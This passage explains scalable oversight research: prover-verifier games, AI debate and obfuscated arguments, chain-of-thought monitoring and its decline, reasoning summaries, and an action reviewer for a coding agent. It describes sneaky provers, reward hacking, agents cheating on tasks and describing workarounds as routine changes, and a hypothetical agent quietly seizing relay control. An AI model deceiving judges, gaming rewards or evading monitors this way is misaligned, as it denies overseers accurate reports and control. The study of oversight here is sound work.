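Coherent reasoning, which they relied on less, was a better sign that an answer was right. Using an AI judge instead of a person doesn't remove the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges, and plausible explanations made all of them except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accept more answers, both right and wrong.

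### Training a model against a deliberate deceiver

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change what training rewards, using school maths problems with known answers. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on this model's solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

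The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns points for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns points for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

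The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a verifier trained on all these tricks still accepts. The prover now loses points if it convinces the verifier of a wrong answer. In a simplified version of the rule, the correct answer about the hospital would earn 0.55 points and the wrong one would lose 0.85.

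OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and gets 75. A reader can't find the later mistake without going back to the question.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check its work as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. People also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

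Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, which is close to training on approval. In the early rounds the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%, although the prover took longer to fool later verifiers. People's ability to judge the solutions didn't clearly improve, but this result also comes from a flawed pilot.

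A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily. This is another reason not to check a summariser with a copy of itself.

### The cost in accuracy

The game kept only about half of the accuracy gained by training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original figures at about 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it. A company that trained its models this way would give up a good deal of ability for text that people can check, and its competitors might not do the same.

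Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax came from making one model solve the problem and explain it at the same time. Kim and Lee split the work between a solver, trained only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier. The translator lost points if it changed the solver's answer or made one of the solver's wrong answers unusually convincing. As in the original game, there was also a sneaky translator that argued for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained on a version of the original game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

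This arrangement closely resembles a planner and a summariser, and suggests that a plan can be explained readably without making the planner less capable. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their translator also only has to preserve the solver's final answer, so it could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument for the same result. That would be fine for someone checking a sum, but not for an engineer looking for a hidden objective.

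### From school maths to a grid plan

Both games need problems with known answers in training, because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. The engineers don't have thousands of past grid plans with known outcomes. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on others, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test this. It would be risky to assume that legibility will carry over, because the lie detectors and probes that researchers trained on easy questions often did much worse on new kinds of question.

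The human tests were also short and easy. Most adults could solve a school maths problem in a few minutes, so the tests relied on a 45-second limit to make the task difficult. People may judge such a solution correctly because they can nearly solve the problem already. An engineer reading about a plan beyond anyone's ability wouldn't have that advantage, and more time might not make up for it.

A maths problem also has one final answer, and if that answer is wrong, something in the solution is wrong. The grid summary has no final answer that would reveal an omission. The engineers could adapt the game by planting harmful steps in practice plans and rewarding a sneaky summariser for hiding them, since they would then know the correct answer. But a verifier that saw only the four-page summary would find nothing false in it. It would need access to the plan and a way to tell which of the 10,000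 steps to check.

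## Debate between two AI models before a weaker judge

A second model could find the right step for the engineers if it had read the whole plan and were rewarded for showing that the summary was wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Each model therefore gains by pointing out what the other left out. Because the reward comes from the judge's verdict, developers don't need problems with known answers, which the prover-verifier game required.

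The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win. If the claim is false, training produces two models that are good at misleading the judge.

### A debate over one step

Suppose the engineers ask two models whether to approve the grid plan. The defender argues for approval and gives them its four-page summary. The critic argues against it because step 7,204 disconnects a hospital's backup supply for a night. The defender replies that step 7,190 brings a mobile generator to the hospital that evening. The critic answers that step 7,198 sends the generator on to a pumping station before midnight. The defender concedes. An engineer opens the plan at step 7,198 and confirms that the generator leaves.

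The engineers might change their minds after any statement, so the debate should continue, even if they feel sure, until one model has no further argument that it predicts would change their verdict. The defender also can't propose a different plan partway through, since that would concede that the critic was right about the original.

The engineers have to read step 7,198 in the plan itself, because if either model could make up the text of a step, the engineers couldn't settle the argument. They also need to understand why a hospital without backup power is a problem, but they don't need to have thought of hospitals beforehand. A single adviser could have won their approval by never mentioning step 7,204.

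After losing enough debates like this one, the defender should learn to mention such steps in its first answer. Irving and colleagues expected developers to hold debates mainly during training, after which people could use the first answer without a debate.

### Why the judge can follow a single line of argument

A complete case for the plan would cover every possible objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, of which the engineers see one. That one is enough if both models play perfectly, because the critic chooses its strongest objection, and a defender that can answer it could also have answered the weaker ones. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't judge an expert's opening move but can count the score at the end of the game.

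Another example uses prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a model says there are 78,499. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total. At least one of them has to be wrong, and the opponent says which. The model divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge settles a claim about a million numbers with about 20 additions and one check.

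Roughly, the complexity result is that a judge who can make only quick checks can settle questions that would take far too long to work through directly, provided both debaters play perfectly. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly in a debate with polynomially many statements.

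If H is the judge's verdict on question q and the x's are the statements, the first debater can win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. With a single adviser, the formula becomes ∃x H(q, x) = 1. That covers only NP, the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly. PSPACE includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

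Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real models don't play perfectly. They tested the idea on a small scale with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture, and two programs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. This raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### An error that neither debater can find

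*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters and argued over physics problems too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and changes to the rules could counter most of them. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant, as the summariser might with "consolidated maintenance access". The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and its answers can't be adjusted to suit what has been said since.

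Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose the defender wants to prove the false claim that no district will lose power. It picks something neither model can settle, such as whether peak demand in the north will stay below 400 megawatts, and makes two sub-claims:

- Peak demand in the north will stay below 400 megawatts.
- If it does, no district will lose power.

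Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of these statements is false. (In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition isn't met.) Neither the critic nor the defender can tell which one. A slightly more elaborate version of the trick splits each sub-claim in two, again leaving only one false statement in the whole argument. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 sub-claims, all of them plausible.

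Suppose an argument has 1,000 sub-claims and one of them is false. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error, so it picks a sub-claim at random for the engineers to check. If the engineers never make mistakes, the defender wins 999 debates out of 1,000. An honest defender with 1,000 true sub-claims would win all 1,000, so training would hardly favour honesty. If the engineers misjudge one sub-claim in 100, the honest defender loses about 10 debates in 1,000 and the dishonest one about 11.

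The engineers can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones may also be long. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, so a critic that says "there must be a mistake somewhere" could be telling the truth or bluffing.

A critic can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. To say which statement is false, the critic would need to know something about the factors, and finding them is far harder than running the test. The judge might recognise this trick, but the dishonest arguments about physics looked much like honest ones.

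The planner might be in a similar position. It could have learned from thousands of simulated grids that plans of this kind cause blackouts, yet be unable to find the error in someone else's 1,000-step argument that this one won't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the range of questions debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions where one debater can write out a whole proof and a judge can check it quickly using random choices.

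### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form people could judge. For the grid, the defender would have to justify all 10,000 steps before the debate began.

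Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid that cost. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the error. It only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate works like this:

1. The prover says that the plan is safe, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward if the estimator agrees.
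2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover predicted the wrong direction, it pays the estimator.
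5. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The stakes rise each time.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check, and the estimator's probability is compared with that verdict.

Suppose, for example, that the prover splits its false claim into 1,000 sub-claims at once. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true, which is consistent with its view that the conclusion is false. The prover now has to pick a sub-claim and say that 99.9% is too low. It will be right 999 times out of 1,000, gaining 0.001 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.999. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from hiding the error, even though the estimator never finds it.

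In the real protocol, the prover splits each claim into only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can counter a dishonest prover using little more computing than the prover. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular plan.

For an honest prover to win, the argument also has to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. (The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three further authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

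A hospital that needs only one of its three power supplies is a very stable case. It loses power only if all three fail, so if each has a 1% chance of failing, the hospital has at most a 1% chance of losing power, and ρ is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4.

The grid plan is much less stable if its safety depends on every step. Suppose 1,000 steps all have to go right, and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. If no two steps ever fail together, the plan is certain to fail even though each step is 99.9% likely to go right, and ρ is 1,000. An estimator could doubt such a plan while being almost right about every step. An honest prover would then have almost nothing to correct, and the protocol would reject the plan even if it was safe.

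That is the better way to fail, since the estimator's guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability. But the method might reject most plans worth having. Training could also require a lot of debates, because the number needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and two rounds would take about a million if ρ is 1,000.

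The honest prover must also know whether each sub-claim it uses is true. A planner that relies on learned intuition may know that a plan will work but be unable to break the reason into sub-claims it can judge correctly.

### Experiments with a hidden text

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions short enough that an error can be found. Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Their results are therefore better evidence about ordinary omissions and mistakes than about obfuscation.

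Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't read. AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help and 76% after reading a debate. People answered 60% correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Judges also did better with debate than with a single adviser, as they had in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters were people.

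Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), but tried a wider range of tasks, including maths, coding and logic. Debate again did better than a single adviser. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge had all the same information.

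Part of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore came from debaters showing the judge evidence it lacked. This is encouraging for the engineers, who are allowed to read the plan but don't have time to, and so are in nearly the same position as a judge who can't see the story.

### Debates with human judges

People often come to a question with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser for judges who had mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and found that debate helped. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. About half started with a false belief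 about their topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The two methods ended 8.8 percentage points apart, a smaller gap than the changes in accuracy suggest, because the debate group started lower. The debate group's final accuracy was also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

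Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Only about a quarter of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75% of those were right. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

A debater may also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories whose culprit was known. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. This probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed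 at least one AI judge. They also didn't test a single adviser, who could use the same tactics unopposed.

Doing their own research may not protect engineers from this problem. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after looking things up online, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of two simple oversight methods had an overall advantage, though the researchers caution against concluding much about more elaborate methods from this result.

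### Debates with AI judges

A company that trains models on millions of debates would need AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that AI judges benefit from debate less reliably than people do. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before a debate to 78.9% after it. Its accuracy fell similarly with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90.4% after debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

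*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed. Neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes the single adviser a fairer comparison than in the older experiments. The table shows how adding a critic changed the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

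| Debater | Weaker judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the engineers could test for both conditions on practice plans before relying on a critic. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds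 of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

This might not hold for harder disputes, or for debaters under pressure to win. Weak judges may also do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this made the weakest judges 6.3 points more accurate on average, but two stronger judges 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Cooperation would be risky if both models had the same hidden objective. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that even debate assumes the two models really compete. It also found that more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them.

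### Training models to win debates

All of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, so they don't show what happens when models are trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

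Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic stops models from learning to win approval for wrong answers, the problem Wen and colleagues found. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

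The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because when nobody has the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

It is less clear that the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques for 28 problems and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate when there was no critic, but not when there was one. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

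Training a critic can also backfire. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In Kenton and colleagues' own early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Such a critic would have the engineers reject every plan, good or bad. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also stops the critic from explaining complicated faults. A critic could easily warn the engineers about step 7,204 in 150 words, but it would struggle to show that a few hundred scattered steps together give the planner control of the relays.

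## A second model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions

A debate over every decision would be slow and expensive, so companies that deploy AI agents usually have one other model check the agents' work. This model, called a monitor or reviewer, reads what an agent has done or is about to do, then raises a flag, blocks the action or writes a summary for a person. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a monitor checks Astra, a model released in September 2026, whenever it uses tools, for example to run a command.

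An agent's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards a decision. A monitor may receive the full trace, a condensed version, or only the agent's actions. Suppose an agent is carrying out part of the grid plan, and its trace includes the sentence "One account for all the relays would let me make later changes without asking." It makes 300 edits, each moving one relay to that account. The condensed trace reads "The agent considered how to simplify maintenance access." A monitor with the full trace could flag the motive at once. A monitor with only the actions would have to notice a pattern across 300 edits, and one with only the condensed trace would find nothing odd.

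More context often helps. OpenAI's code reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole code base and run the code than when it saw only the proposed change.

### Why an unfaithful trace can still be useful

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can misrepresent a model's reasoning. The model may reach an answer first and then write reasons for it. It may need to write the words to reach its answer, even though they don't describe the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. An engineer who wanted to know why the planner put the eastern substation first couldn't rely on a trace with any of these faults.

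A monitor often has to answer only the easier question of whether the trace contains evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose the agent writes in its trace that it is moving the relays to one account to save the engineers time, when the real cause is a habit it picked up in training. The trace is unfaithful about the reason, but the monitor can still see from it where the relays are going. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires that whenever a model succeeds at a misdeed that requires reasoning, its trace contains the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. The trace can leave out everything else that influenced the model.

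Davies and Bearman, by contrast, list faithfulness among five conditions for monitoring. The other four are that the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks, that people can read the text, that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and that the trace adds information beyond the actions themselves. The two views are compatible if the trace only has to be faithful about the misdeed. Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations similarly required them to be accurate only about the question someone is deciding.

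Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. In one of their two studies, three openly available models analysed code for security flaws. The researchers removed a pattern in one model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. That is weak evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer.

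A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but it gave the right label to only 42% of this model's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same materials agreed moderately well, so the task wasn't hopeless. A trace may be connected to a model's real reasoning, then, and still be of little use to a monitor that doesn't understand the subject.

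In the other study, a model answered factual questions after reading that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. In all 22 test cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the model's answer. But anyone who knew the correct answers could have done as well without the trace, by looking only at the model's final choice. Although most of the traces mentioned the expert, Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the traces described the expert's influence accurately, because seven attempts to locate that influence inside the model failed.

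Neither study contains an unfaithful trace that demonstrably helped a monitor, so they are better evidence for the paper's warning than for the usefulness of unfaithful traces. Li and colleagues want every claim about monitoring to state what the monitor saw, how it compared with a simple baseline, and which links between the model's calculation and the monitor's verdict nobody has tested.

Traces can reveal influences that a model's answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at openly available models that had followed a misleading hint. A monitor that read only their answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace mentioned the hint's influence. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it.

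A trace should be more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a small Qwen model as it judged whether requests were safe. In easy cases the model soon ignored the error, so the trace mostly didn't contribute to its judgement. In hard cases the error had a lasting effect on the model's activations. But the paper defined hard cases as those where an inserted error damaged the model's performance, so we would expect some lasting effect.

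Models now need their traces for fewer tasks. According to OpenAI, when the AI Security Institute made Astra answer without a trace, Astra could solve about half of competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The 30.9-minute figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, models could commit a growing range of misdeeds without leaving evidence in a trace.

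### How much monitors catch

The clearest comparison comes from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 records in which AI agents got credit for a computer task by cheating. GPT-5.4 read versions of these records and scored each for suspiciousness, and the researchers compared the scores with those of 2,352 honest records. The table shows how much cheating GPT-5.4 caught when the researchers allowed it to flag 5% of the honest records by mistake.

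| What the monitor read | Cheating caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and the full trace | 82% | 0.97 |
| Actions and a trace rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 62% | 0.95 |
| Actions alone | 44% | 0.92 |

Removing the trace lowers AUROC only slightly but nearly halves the amount of cheating the monitor catches. The drop in cheating caught matters more to an overseer who has time for only a few false alarms. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when cheating is rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs involved cheating, the monitor would catch about eight with the trace and four without it, and would flag about 500 honest runs either way.

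OpenAI makes a similar comparison with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The question may be whether a hint changed the model's answer, which steps it took to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

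A second model can detect some misdeeds from an agent's actions alone. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be obvious without a reasoning trace. But if an agent gives the grid engineers a poor forecast of demand, its actions won't show whether it did so on purpose or couldn't do any better, though its reasoning trace might.

On most of these tests, a monitor that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions were more revealing than the older model's, but a monitor that read everything still generally did worse with Astra. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. It also uses milder language. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code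 reorganisation. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. The engineers would learn equally little from "consolidated maintenance access" whether or not the concealment was deliberate.

Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also found recent models harder to monitor, although Google says the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon are still legible. All three companies publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to traces, but they use different tasks and measures, so the results can't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

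Nobody has fully explained the decline. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies training that rewards the wrong behaviour as one possible cause. OpenAI is still investigating what happened with Astra, and warns that declines as large in future models would soon leave it far less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking at alternatives, including monitors that read activations. None of the models in these results had been told to hide anything, and monitors generally do worse against a model that is trying to evade them.

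### Summaries shown in place of traces

Most users of commercial models never see a raw trace. Davies and Bearman say companies hold traces back because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what customers could see in May 2026. OpenAI provided only summaries. Anthropic had settings for the full text, a summary or nothing, and some of its models showed nothing by default. Google displayed its models' reasoning in one of its developer tools but was less clear about whether other software could access it.

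An AI model writes these summaries, and it is typically cheaper and less capable than the model whose reasoning it summarises. So a customer who reads one is in much the same position as the grid engineers with their four pages.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries with the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, which was about five times as long. One summary contained none of the mathematics and covered only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to format its answer. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus models, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The derivation may therefore justify an answer the model had already reached, and a summary that gave only the derivation could mislead an overseer into thinking the answer came from it.

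Summaries may also make reasoning look more certain than it was. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summariser can remove the hesitation, changes of direction and self-correction that would help a monitor judge how confident the model was. They didn't test how often this happens.

These comparisons show that summaries lose information, but they don't measure how much misbehaviour a monitor would miss as a result. The rewritten traces in *Terminal Wrench* give a rough idea. Removing explicit mentions of cheating cut the monitor's catch rate from 82% to 62%, even though it could still see every action. A summariser that left out the same sentences, because they seemed unimportant or to make the account more coherent, could have a similar effect.

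The value of a summary also depends on its reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Algaba and colleagues measured how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether a model's answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and with how much of the original prompt the reader could see.

Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. According to OpenAI, up to 80% of them were missing when the AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The institute had intended to use such summaries for monitoring.

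Even readers with full access to a model's reasoning sometimes need a summariser. The institute found that Astra's writing is more compressed than that of earlier models and has more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published traces from one case of agent misbehaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them. Readers of that report could at least compare each interpretation with the original, which customers who receive only a summary can't do.

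### A reviewer that approves actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission first, and users approved 93% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading the requests. In auto mode, a reviewer that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model decides instead.

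Claude Code can read and search files without review, and it can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the reviewer before they take effect.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the exact actions that the agent proposes. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about those actions, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user agreed earlier. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But without those results, if the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

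When Anthropic let the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. When the reviewer saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

This seems to contradict *Terminal Wrench*, where reading the trace made the monitor much better. The kind of fault probably explains the difference. Many of the cheating agents wrote openly about cheating, so their traces revealed it. An overeager agent has no bad motive to reveal, and its reasons for deleting a file may be a good argument for deleting it.

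The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The table gives Anthropic's error rates.

| Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions from staff sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
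| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

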